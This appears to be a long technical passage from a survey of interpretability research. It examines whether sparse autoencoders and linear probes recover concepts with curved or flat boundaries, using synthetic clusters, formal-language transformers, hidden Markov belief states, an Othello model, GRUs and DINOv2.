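For the separability experiment, they placed six clusters in a plane, 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units away from it. Each cluster had a standard deviation of about 0.15 in every direction. They drew a million points per cluster and used 70% of them to train ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders, each with 128 latents and at several levels of sparsity.

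The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on one outer cluster but at most about 0.5 on one inner cluster. The best SpaDE latents reached 1 on both. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both, although the best one isolated the outer cluster quite well.

The convex hull criterion explains why half-planes fail on the inner clusters. The three outer centres form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 units from the origin. Each inner centre lies 1 unit from the origin, towards the middle of a side, so it is half a unit inside the triangle. Any half-plane that contains an inner centre therefore also contains at least one outer centre.

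The best score that a half-plane could reach follows from these positions, though Hindupur and colleagues don't calculate it. Suppose the inner cluster is at 60 degrees and its outer neighbours are at 0 and 120 degrees. Along the direction at 30 degrees, the inner centre is at 0.87 and the first neighbour at 2.60, while the other four centres are at 0 or below. The half-plane beyond 0.43 therefore contains nearly all of these two clusters and almost nothing else. Its precision is one half and its recall is almost 1, so its F1 score is about 2/3. No half-plane does noticeably better, because one that contains most of the inner cluster also contains nearly all of at least one outer cluster.

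The trained latents thus performed worse than even their shape allows. One likely reason is that they pointed straight outwards through the inner cluster. In that direction, the inner centre is at 1 and both neighbours are at 1.5, so a half-plane that contains the inner cluster also contains both neighbours. Its precision is one third and its F1 score is 0.5, the ceiling in the experiment. This would also explain why the ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three of the clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm merged them.

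Training doesn't directly reward a latent for excluding a cluster. All four types of SAE had similar reconstruction errors, despite very different F1 scores. When many latents could be active, TopK used just two, as perpendicular axes for all the data. Even the smallest $k$ in the experiment, 4, was more than is needed to locate a point in a plane.

The shape of TopK's receptive fields doesn't explain its low scores, because all six clusters lie in different directions from the origin. A TopK encoder with $k = 4$ could have four identical latents pointing at each cluster, using 24 of its 128 latents, but training didn't find this solution. Each set of four would be active only within 30 degrees of its cluster's direction, a wedge that contains 99.9% of an inner cluster and almost nothing from the others.

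SpaDE's latents had the opposite tendency. They were so specialised that the clustering algorithm split one of the six clusters in two.

### What a latent's F1 score shows

If a ReLU latent has an F1 score of 1 for a concept, the concept is linearly separable in the data used, since the edge of the latent's receptive field is a separating hyperplane. A low score doesn't prove that the concept isn't linearly separable. A perfect score for a TopK or SpaDE latent is no evidence about linear separability, since these encoders can isolate concepts whether or not they are linearly separable.

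In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show how large the gap between a latent and the best flat boundary can be. Their data contain 16,384 features that are linear by design, each with a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 34 features at varying strengths. Some features form hierarchies, in which one feature occurs only with another, as "dog" does with "animal".

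Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean F1 score of 0.974. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first few latents give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and their latents averaged about 0.88 at best. The probes' boundaries are flat, so the SAEs' lower scores don't indicate that any feature needs a curved one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the gap to width, since an SAE with 4,096 latents has to represent 16,384 features and ends up mixing some of them. Sparsity also matters, since recall rose and precision fell when they let more latents be active at once.

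The rule that enforces sparsity can matter even more. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which distributes the active latents across a batch instead of giving each activation exactly $k$, recovered 3 of the 3,200. Geometry can't explain the difference because it was the same for both.

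With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three architectures recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the features.

F1 scores also depend on how common the concepts are. In the six-cluster experiment, the best half-plane for an inner cluster scores 2/3 because all clusters have the same number of points. With the clusters in the same positions, the same half-plane would score 0.17 if the outer clusters had ten times as many points as the inner ones, and 0.95 if they had a tenth as many.

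The label can also cause a low score. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that a concept such as "the letter L" may combine two features in the network, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. If the two are equally common and each has its own perfect latent, each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half for the letter as a whole. Its F1 score is 2/3, the same as for the half-plane that contains one cluster too many. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting precision and recall separately. Low precision suggests that the latent is also active for neighbouring concepts, while low recall suggests that the concept is split across several latents.

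### Five clusters with different dimensions

For the dimension experiment, Hindupur and colleagues placed five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and each had equal variance in every direction of its subspace. Each cluster's subspace contained those of all the lower-dimensional clusters. All five had the same total variance, so the higher-dimensional clusters varied less in each direction.

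Each SAE had 512 latents. The researchers divided its reconstruction error on a cluster by the cluster's variance, so an SAE that always output the cluster's centre would have an error of 100%. They wanted to know which SAEs could get below 20%.

TopK got below 20% on a cluster only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, and it activated the same number of latents for every cluster. The other three types activated more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, the number of active SpaDE latents almost equalled the dimension of each cluster.

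The researchers tested TopK only at powers of two from 4 to 256, and each cluster's dimension is 2 less than a power of two. For the cluster with 30 dimensions, $k = 16$ was too small and $k = 32$ was enough. The threshold could be anywhere between 16 and 32, so the experiment doesn't show that it equals the cluster's dimension.

A calculation that is not in their paper suggests that a good TopK code could get below 20% with a much smaller $k$. Suppose an SAE has two latents for each axis of a cluster, pointing in opposite directions. For each point, it keeps the $k$ coordinates with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. If a coordinate follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, the share of coordinates with an absolute value above $t$ is

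$$p = 2\,(1 - \Phi(t)),$$

and these coordinates hold a share

$$p + 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

of the variance, where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. At $t = 1$, these shares are 32% and 80%. About a third of the axes therefore hold 80% of the variance for each point, though which axes these are varies from point to point. For the cluster with 30 dimensions, a $k$ of about 10 would be enough, and for the one with 126 dimensions, about 41.

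With $k = 16$, this code would leave 6 or 7% of the variance of the 30-dimensional cluster unexplained, whereas the trained TopK SAE left more than 20%. A fixed $k$ is still a limit when it is very small. With $k = 8$, even this code would leave about two thirds of the variance of the largest cluster unexplained.

The code would also have fitted into the experiment's SAEs. Because the subspaces are nested, 252 latents, two for each of 126 axes, would serve all five clusters, and each SAE had 512. If the clusters shared one centre, a TopK encoder could compute the code exactly, since its scores would be the coordinates and their negatives. It could also use fewer latents for clusters of lower dimension, because Hindupur and colleagues' TopK encoder replaces negative scores with zero before it selects the top $k$. This makes $k$ only a maximum, and a point in the smallest cluster would have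 just six positive scores.

The actual clusters had different centres, and representing them takes some extra latents. Still, the calculation suggests that part of TopK's failure came from training rather than from the fixed $k$. The linear encoder may also have contributed, because the right latents are harder to choose when they overlap than when they are perpendicular. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that encoders of this type can be too weak to find good sparse codes even when the decoder's vectors are fixed in advance. That paper uses an encoder that revises its code in five steps.

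But a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily find the right features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose latents one after another, explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their F1 scores fell. They conclude that the more expressive encoder exploited chance overlaps between features.

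Because the subspaces are nested, all five clusters vary along the same six directions, and an efficient SAE should reuse latents for those directions. Hindupur and colleagues, however, treat latents that are active for several clusters as a sign that an SAE has failed to keep concepts apart. By this measure, SpaDE did well at all sparsity levels shown, while ReLU and JumpReLU did badly when many latents were active. The measure favours separate latents for each cluster even where shared latents would describe the data more accurately.

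### Mixtures of curved manifolds

In both cluster experiments, each activation belongs to exactly one concept. In the benchmark from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, published in April 2026, each activation is a sum of several concepts, and each concept has its own manifold. The benchmark contains 48 manifolds: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. The researchers placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, centred it on the origin and rescaled it to the same average size as the others. The rescaling removes some variety, since circles that differed only in radius become identical except for orientation.

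They made each activation by choosing four manifolds at random, picking a random point on each, and adding the four points together with a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million activations, using nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25. Because they knew what each manifold had contributed to every activation, they could check which latents represented that manifold.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which latents can represent a manifold.

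| Regime | Latents used for the manifold | When they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | few, about as many as its linear dimension | together, at every point |
| Shattering | many | separately, each on its own piece |
| Dilution | many | in overlapping groups that change along the manifold |

If a circle is shattered, for instance, each latent is active on one short arc. If it is diluted, several latents are active at every point, and the set of active latents changes gradually around the circle.

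To tell the regimes apart without knowing the manifolds, the researchers record only whether each latent is active and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. It gives every pair of latents $a$ and $b$ a coupling $J_{ab}$. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of other latents. The signed cohesion of a group $G$ is the average sign over all its pairs:

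$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

Capture means that the group has about as many latents as the manifold has linear dimensions and that $\rho$ is close to 1. In the other two regimes, the group is much larger. A value of $\rho$ near −1 indicates shattering, and a value in between indicates dilution.

As $k$ increased, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. However, the label "shattering" fits the lowest values of $k$ only loosely. The paper's definition requires each latent to cover a piece of one manifold, but at these values the paper describes latents that several unrelated manifolds share.

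Two of the paper's measures also give different best values of $k$ for capture. The first is how much of a manifold's contribution the SAE still explains when only the few latents whose decoder vectors best fit that contribution are left on. This score peaked near $k = 4$. The second is based on the couplings, which fell into clean groups, one per manifold, when $k$ was between about 8 and 16.

Counting dimensions favours the higher range. The manifolds have an average linear dimension of about 2.6, so the four in a typical activation have about ten dimensions in total. Four active latents can't represent ten dimensions that vary independently. The peak near 4 may therefore be the best compromise under a tight limit on active latents, rather than a sign that they capture whole manifolds.

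Strict capture is impossible for many of these shapes if latents can't be negative. A circle around the origin has linear dimension 2, but rebuilding the whole circle takes at least three latents, because two can reach only the points between their directions. The paper's theorem about capture avoids this problem by assuming an idealised encoder that may use negative values. It guarantees capture when the reconstruction error is small, $k$ decoder vectors span the manifold's subspace and no two decoder vectors are too similar. For a three-dimensional subspace, the cosine between any two decoder vectors has to be below 0.2.

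The linear dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, just below the 128 available. Random subspaces of this total size are almost certainly independent, so in principle a linear map could separate the 48 contributions. By the paper's definition, superposition begins only when the total exceeds the width of the space, so this benchmark has none. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain the fragmentation, and the benchmark doesn't show how much worse the fragmentation would become with superposition.

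The manifolds could still be recovered when the SAEs failed to capture them. The researchers grouped latents by coupling strength, without using labels, and the groups reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types.

### How the choice of geometry affects the results

These experiments establish a mechanism by which SAEs fail when concepts have certain shapes. The failures are roughly the ones that the SAEs' receptive fields predict, though often larger. In a shorter workshop version of their paper, Hindupur and colleagues base their argument on synthetic data alone. But they chose the shapes themselves, and modest changes would have removed the effect.

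The inner clusters in the plane are nonlinearly separable only because the outer centres are more than twice as far from the origin as the inner ones. With distances of 1 and 1.8 instead of 1 and 3, a line could separate each centre from the other five. Rescaling every activation to the same length, as language models do before many of their computations, would also make each cluster linearly separable, because all six would lie on one circle.

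Crowding also matters. Each outer neighbour lies at $3 \cos 60° = 1.5$ along an inner cluster's direction, further out than the inner cluster itself. Directions in a large space can be much closer to perpendicular. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 768-dimensional space, the cosine between a feature and its most similar neighbour averages about 0.15. At that angle, a neighbour would have to be almost seven times as long as the inner cluster to lie further along its direction. Only measurements on trained networks can determine whether concepts there are crowded and unequal enough for this to happen.

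How concepts combine also affects which SAE looks best. SpaDE, which is prototype-based, suits mutually exclusive clusters. But if every activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, both of radius 1 and in perpendicular planes, a prototype close to the activations is about 1 unit or more from either circle. No set of such prototypes can therefore trace one circle separately from the other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves a general version of this and leaves prototype-based SAEs out of its synthetic benchmark for that reason.

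The paper also doesn't claim that real networks add up manifolds in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are similarly cautious about their own data. They had to guess how many features a language model has and how strongly those features overlap, because nobody knows, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. They regard their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when every feature is linear is unlikely to work on a real language model. But an SAE that succeeds on synthetic data may still fail on shapes that the data left out.

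## Small models trained on formal languages and other artificial sequences

In the synthetic experiments, researchers decided where every concept lay. When they instead train a small network on artificial sequences, they choose only the rules that generate the sequences, and training determines the geometry. They still know each token's correct label because they know which rule produced it.

### Grammars that label their own sentences

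Many of these experiments use a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, each with a probability. A tiny grammar might have three rules and a list of words for each part of speech:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP V | 1 |
| NP → N | 0.7 |
| NP → Adj NP | 0.3 |

S is the starting symbol, and the others stand for noun phrase, verb, noun and adjective. A program starts with S and applies rules until only V, N and Adj are left, then replaces each of these with a random word from its list. "Small old dogs bark" uses the third rule twice and the second once, so its pattern has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 6%. The grammar is context-free because the options for replacing a symbol don't depend on its neighbours.

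Generating a sentence from a grammar also labels its words and phrases. "Dogs" is a noun because it replaced an N, and "small old dogs" is a noun phrase because it came from an NP. These labels are certain, although the network may organise its activations by some other property.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, use a larger grammar for a fragment of English, with vertical bars between the alternatives:

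$$\begin{aligned}
\text{S} &\to \text{NP VP}\\
\text{NP} &\to \text{Pro} \mid \text{N} \mid \text{Adj N} \mid \text{NP Conj NP}\\
\text{VP} &\to \text{V} \mid \text{V NP} \mid \text{VP Adv} \mid \text{VP Conj VP}
\end{aligned}$$

Phrases can contain phrases of the same kind, so sentences have no maximum length. Each of the six parts of speech (pronouns, nouns, adjectives, conjunctions, verbs and adverbs) has ten words. Two-layer transformers that learned to predict the next word produced grammatical sentences more than 99% of the time.

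### Parts of speech in a two-layer transformer

Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on this grammar. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on the residual stream between the two layers.

The parts of speech formed clusters in the first three principal components. Different parts of speech needed different numbers of components to explain 99% of their variance, and TopK needed a different $k$ for each to bring the reconstruction error below 5% of the variance. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 score of 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. The setup favored the other encoders, since the researchers reported those encoders' best results from a range of settings but ran SpaDE with settings that had worked on the synthetic clusters. They concluded that parts of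 speech seem to differ both in intrinsic dimension and in how linearly separable they are.

However, the 99% count measures linear dimension. If an activation depended only on the current word, the ten nouns would be ten points, with an intrinsic dimension of 0 and a linear dimension of at most 9. Any further variation has to come from context. It probably comes partly from the word's position in the sentence, which SpaDE's codes for a part of speech also reflected.

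The grammar may also explain why the counts differ. Menon and colleagues point out that only a noun can follow an adjective, wherever the adjective is. A verb can follow a subject noun but not an object noun. To predict well, the network has to distinguish the two kinds of noun somewhere, but it has no such reason to divide the adjectives. This may give nouns extra dimensions, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

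The evidence about linear separability is weaker because it consists only of the latents' F1 scores. A supervised linear probe would test separability directly, but the experiment doesn't include one.

Such a probe would probably succeed, because the grammar has at most 60 words and the activations have 128 dimensions. If each word belongs to only one part of speech and its activations form a tight cluster, the words behave much like 60 points in 128 dimensions. By Cover's count, a hyperplane can then separate the ten nouns from the other 50 words, as one could for any ten words picked at random. A linear probe's success would therefore show little about grammar, though its failure would be informative.

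The first layer could in principle undo this separation by moving one word's activations far apart in different contexts, and a word that appears on two lists would need context anyway. But the layer adds to the word's starting vector rather than replacing it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) also studied grammars in which each lowest-level symbol stands for a bag of interchangeable tokens, much like a part of speech. The models encoded the bag directly in the starting vectors, before they used any context.

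If parts of speech are linearly separable here, the low ReLU scores need another explanation, such as poor reconstruction. Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how often the resulting sentences were grammatical. Without normalisation, the rate was 92% for TopK SAEs and 0.3% for ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latents. A ReLU SAE with two opposite latents for each of the 128 axes could reconstruct every activation exactly, so the poor reconstruction must come from the penalty or the training rather than the shape of the receptive fields. These figures are averages over many settings, including bad ones, so some ReLU SAEs may have done much better.

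In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, single latents closely matched several parts of speech, with correlations of 0.93 for conjunctions, 0.96 for verbs, 0.985 for adjectives and 0.999 for adverbs. This suggests that these parts of speech have flat boundaries, because each latent's score is a linear function of the activation, but competition between latents may also have improved the match.

### Latents that detect a concept without controlling it

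Menon and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the latents that track parts of speech. While the transformer generated sentences, they held the adjective latent at a fixed value for every token, trying eleven values from strongly negative to strongly positive. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences changed noticeably. One possible reason is that up to 128 latents could be active at once in these SAEs, so others may have carried the same information.

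They then added a term to the SAE's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = d\big(g(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2),\; \lambda g(l_1) + (1-\lambda) g(l_2)\big).$$

Here $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the latents for two tokens in a sentence, $g$ is the rest of the computation up to the scores for the next word, $d$ is the mean squared difference and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is zero if mixing the latents of two tokens mixes the outputs in the same proportion. It therefore favors latents that the rest of the network processes linearly.

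With this term, changing the adjective latent changed the share of nouns as the grammar predicts, although large changes made many sentences ungrammatical. The researchers found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. They think this is because what can follow these words doesn't depend on the words before them, so the second layer can make the prediction without attention. Predicting what follows a noun, pronoun or conjunction requires attention, which is highly nonlinear. If they are right, a hyperplane may separate nouns from other words even though the network uses that information in a highly nonlinear way.

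### Structure that the current word doesn't reveal

Word identity can't explain the results of Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments, because their hardest grammars have only three different words. These grammars have seven levels, with the starting symbol at level 1 and the words at level 7. Each level in between has three symbols, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three from the level below. A string can have up to 729 words. Any short stretch could have come from several rules, so working out the structure requires searching the whole string.

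The researchers trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of width 768, to predict the next word. They then asked whether a linear function of the last layer's activations could tell, for each word, which symbol it came from at each level. The function was

$$G_i(x) = \sum_{r,k} w_{r,i \to k}\, f_r(E_k(x)),$$

where $E_k(x)$ is the activation at position $k$ and each $f_r$ is linear. The weights $w$ depend only on the positions $i$ and $k$, so the whole expression is linear in the activations, even though it combines many of them.

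The table gives percent accuracy on the hardest grammar. GPT encodes positions in the original way, and rotary GPT uses a newer method based on relative position.

| Level of the symbol | GPT | Rotary GPT | Untrained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, just above the words | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| 4 | 94 | 95 | 45 |
| 3 | 88 | 93 | 59 |
| 2, just below the start | 86 | 94 | 69 |

On the easiest of the five grammars with three words, the trained models reached 100% at every level. At some levels, a linear function can extract a considerable amount even from the random weights of the untrained model. Training still adds 17 to 50 percentage points, so it must have made the structure easier to read linearly.

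A function that reads the whole string might do part of the parsing itself. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also restricted it to the activation at a single position, or to that position and its two neighbours. The restricted function could still identify a symbol accurately at the last word of the stretch the symbol had produced. Before that word, the symbol may be uncertain, so a network that reads from left to right can't be expected to encode it.

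These results are better evidence for flat boundaries than results on parts of speech could be. They don't explain the remaining errors, which could come from curved boundaries or from structure that the model did not learn. The second explanation fits the table better, because rotary GPT learned the hardest grammars better than the original GPT, and the same kind of probe was more accurate on it at the upper levels. Comparing these probes with a nonlinear one would test this more directly.

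### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates sequences by moving between states that an observer can't see and emitting a token at each step. One such model emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came up 1 (probability 1/6). The observer then believes that a random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 become equally likely to come next.

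In general, if the row vector $\eta$ holds the probabilities of the states, seeing token $x$ changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call these probabilities belief states. They argue that a transformer trained to predict the next token should represent them, because an ideal predictor has to keep track of them.

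They first trained a transformer on the Mess3 process, which has three states and three tokens. Its belief states lie in a triangle and form a fractal. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the 64-dimensional activations at the end of the residual stream, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

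A linear code can therefore represent an intricate shape. If the regression is accurate, every concept of the form "state 1 has a probability above 0.6" has a flat boundary. No flat boundary within the plane of the triangle separates a small patch in the middle of the pattern from the rest, although one might exist when the other dimensions of the activations are included. Intrinsic and linear dimension also differ here because a fractal's intrinsic dimension need not be a whole number. The Sierpinski triangle, a simpler fractal, has an intrinsic dimension of about 1.58 and a linear dimension of 2.

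For Mess3, however, the network might be representing only its predictions for the next token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that the belief states and next-token probabilities of this process are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can distinguish them. In other processes, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. In the cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit, for example, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after the sequence 1, 0, but the belief states and the probabilities of later tokens differ.

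Shai and colleagues tested whether a linear map could recover belief states from a network's activations, using a process in which every third bit is the XOR of the two random bits before it. The process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. A linear map could not recover them from the end of the residual stream, but it could from the activations of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The researchers expected the difference between layers, because the network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token just before it makes its prediction. Whether a linear map works therefore depends on which layers it reads, and a single layer may not hold the whole belief.

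The second experiment has a weakness that the first does not. If the activations for the 36 beliefs formed 36 tight, linearly independent clusters, regression could map them onto any arrangement of 36 points, including the correct one. The match would then show only that the network distinguishes the beliefs, not that it arranges them in this geometry. Mess3 has far too many belief states for regression to fit an arbitrary arrangement, as the failure with shuffled beliefs confirms.

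The 2026 paper extends the finding to off-the-shelf language models that were not trained on such processes. Each prompt contained a long sequence from a hidden Markov model, and the researchers probed activations after at least 15,000 tokens. They fitted a linear regression to predict belief states on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. The fit on the test positions was good, and clearly better than for shuffled or random belief states. This suggests that linear representations of belief states also occur outside tiny networks trained on a single process.

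### The Othello board and the choice of labels

The Othello model was trained on lists of moves. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes on its activations were almost always right when the stones were labelled "mine" and "yours". The representation had seemed nonlinear because earlier probes were trained to read the stones' colours, and nonlinear probes did this better than linear ones.

These labels suit the model's task. Black and white take turns, and the legal moves depend on which stones belong to the player about to move. A network can use the same computation for both players if it represents ownership instead of colour.

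A simple model shows how this makes colour nonlinearly separable. Let $m$ be 1 if a stone belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If the activation contains both numbers, there are four cases:

| Ownership $m$ | Turn $t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |

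The black cases are at opposite corners of a square, so this is the XOR problem. A line can separate $m = 1$ from $m = -1$, but not black from white. A quadratic probe can separate the colours because the product $mt$ is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe also works if it is restricted to black's turns, when colour and ownership coincide. Linear probes trained on all turns reached accuracies of 62–75%, above the 50% that this model predicts, so the model is incomplete.

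In this model's activations, "my stone" is linearly separable but "black stone" is nonlinearly separable. The boundary for colour is nonlinear because the network represents stones by owner. A researcher who finds a curved boundary should therefore check whether labels that suit the network's task give a flat one. In the English grammar, for instance, "subject noun" and "object noun" might be better labels than "noun".

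This freedom to change labels needs a limit, because a researcher who tries enough labels is bound to find one that is linearly separable. Any hyperplane defines such a label by which side of it an activation is on. "Mine" and "yours" are convincing labels because the rules of the game give a reason to use them that is independent of the probe.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where changing the labels helped for some networks but not the smallest ones. The paper studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector, the hidden state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. Unlike a transformer, which could look back at each token's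 activation, a GRU has to fit the whole sequence into the hidden state.

They first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Then they replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from the hidden state of another sequence. If the GRU has read "X d Y c" and the researchers copy positions 1 and 3 from the hidden state for "b 4 a 1", it should output "b d a c".

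This worked only for the largest networks, so they changed the labels. The second hypothesis was that each subspace stores a pair of neighbouring tokens. Storing pairs could help a GRU that receives its own last output as input, because it can find the pair that begins with that token and output the second token.

The pairs didn't explain the smallest networks either, so the researchers looked at how the GRU updates its state:

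$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new content, $z_t$ is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In a large network, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different times, so each position had its own coordinates. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so every token used the same coordinates and its strength indicated its position. For example, gate values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 would leave three successive tokens in the final state at strengths of about 0.47, 0.05 and 0.005.

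This led to the onion hypothesis, in which changing token A to token B at position $j$ means adding a scaled difference of two learned vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j\,(e_B - e_A).$$

The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the same for every position. The table shows how often each GRU repeated a sequence correctly and how often each kind of change had the intended effect.

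| Size of hidden state | Correct repetition | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Changing the labels from single tokens to pairs made a linear account work for the GRU of size 256 and partly for the one of size 128. Only the onion account worked for the two smallest GRUs.

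Decimal numbers work in a similar way. Suppose a network stores the digits 7, 3 and 5 as the single number 0.735. A threshold at 0.5 separates numbers whose first digit is at least 5 from the rest. No single threshold can do this for the third digit, because the numbers whose third digit is at least 5 form 100 short intervals with gaps between them. Reading the third digit requires subtracting the first two, much like the layer-by-layer onion peeling that Csordás and colleagues describe.

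By contrast, changing the third digit from 5 to 8 always adds 0.003, whatever the other digits are. An onion can thus satisfy the addition condition for a given position while failing the separation condition. It still isn't linear in Olah's sense, because adding 0.03 instead of 0.003 changes a different digit.

The experiments don't directly show that tokens in the small GRUs lack a separating hyperplane. Swapping subspaces is a stricter test than separation, since each position must have its own coordinates that can be replaced without disturbing the others. A linear probe might still recover the tokens stored at the largest scale, just as a threshold can identify a number's first digit. The onion change also works in the largest GRUs, which have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't rule out a linear representation. The case for a nonlinear code in the small GRUs depends both on the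 onion change working and on the linear changes failing.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the search for linear subspaces had failed only because it doesn't work on small hidden states. They trained GRUs of size 64 or less that don't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, and the search succeeded on these. Small size alone doesn't force a GRU to use an onion, then, and feeding the output back seems to play a part. They chose GRUs partly with structured state-space models in mind, a newer family of networks that replaces attention with recurrent connections and so also has to store a sequence in a state of limited size.

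## Vision transformers

Photographs, unlike tokens generated by a grammar, don't come with correct labels. To study the shape of the concept "church" in a vision transformer, a researcher has to decide which images show a church and which of each image's many activations the label describes. That decision affects the main experiment on separability in a vision model.

### Patch, class and register tokens

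DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. The base version divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 588 numbers in total. A linear map turns these numbers into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds another vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid.

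The version of the model used in these experiments also has five tokens that don't correspond to any patch. The class token collects a summary of the whole image, and four registers give the model extra room for information about the image as a whole. All five get this information through attention. An image therefore produces 256 + 1 + 4 = 261 activations per layer.

Different types of token hold different information. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2-base activations from 1.4 million images. Hundreds of latents were active only on register tokens and responded to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Only one latent was active exclusively on the class token.

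Information about an object also spreads beyond the patches that show it. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three latents most important for classification was active all over the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues masked random parts of the images and found that these latents depended mainly on the animal. The representation of a patch of grass can therefore indicate that there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image.

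### Ten classes of photographs

Hindupur and colleagues took 1,500 images from each of the ten classes of Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection with classes that are easy to tell apart. At 261 tokens per image, this gives about 3.9 million activations. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders with 200 latents each on all the tokens, and for each type chose the learning rate that gave the best reconstruction. They then computed F1 scores for every class and reported the five best latents.

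SpaDE's latents scored highest across the classes and reached 1 for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU latents varied from class to class, which Hindupur and colleagues interpret as a sign that some classes are more linearly separable than others. Some of SpaDE's latents responded to recognisable parts of a picture, such as fins, hands, church windows or a dog's snout.

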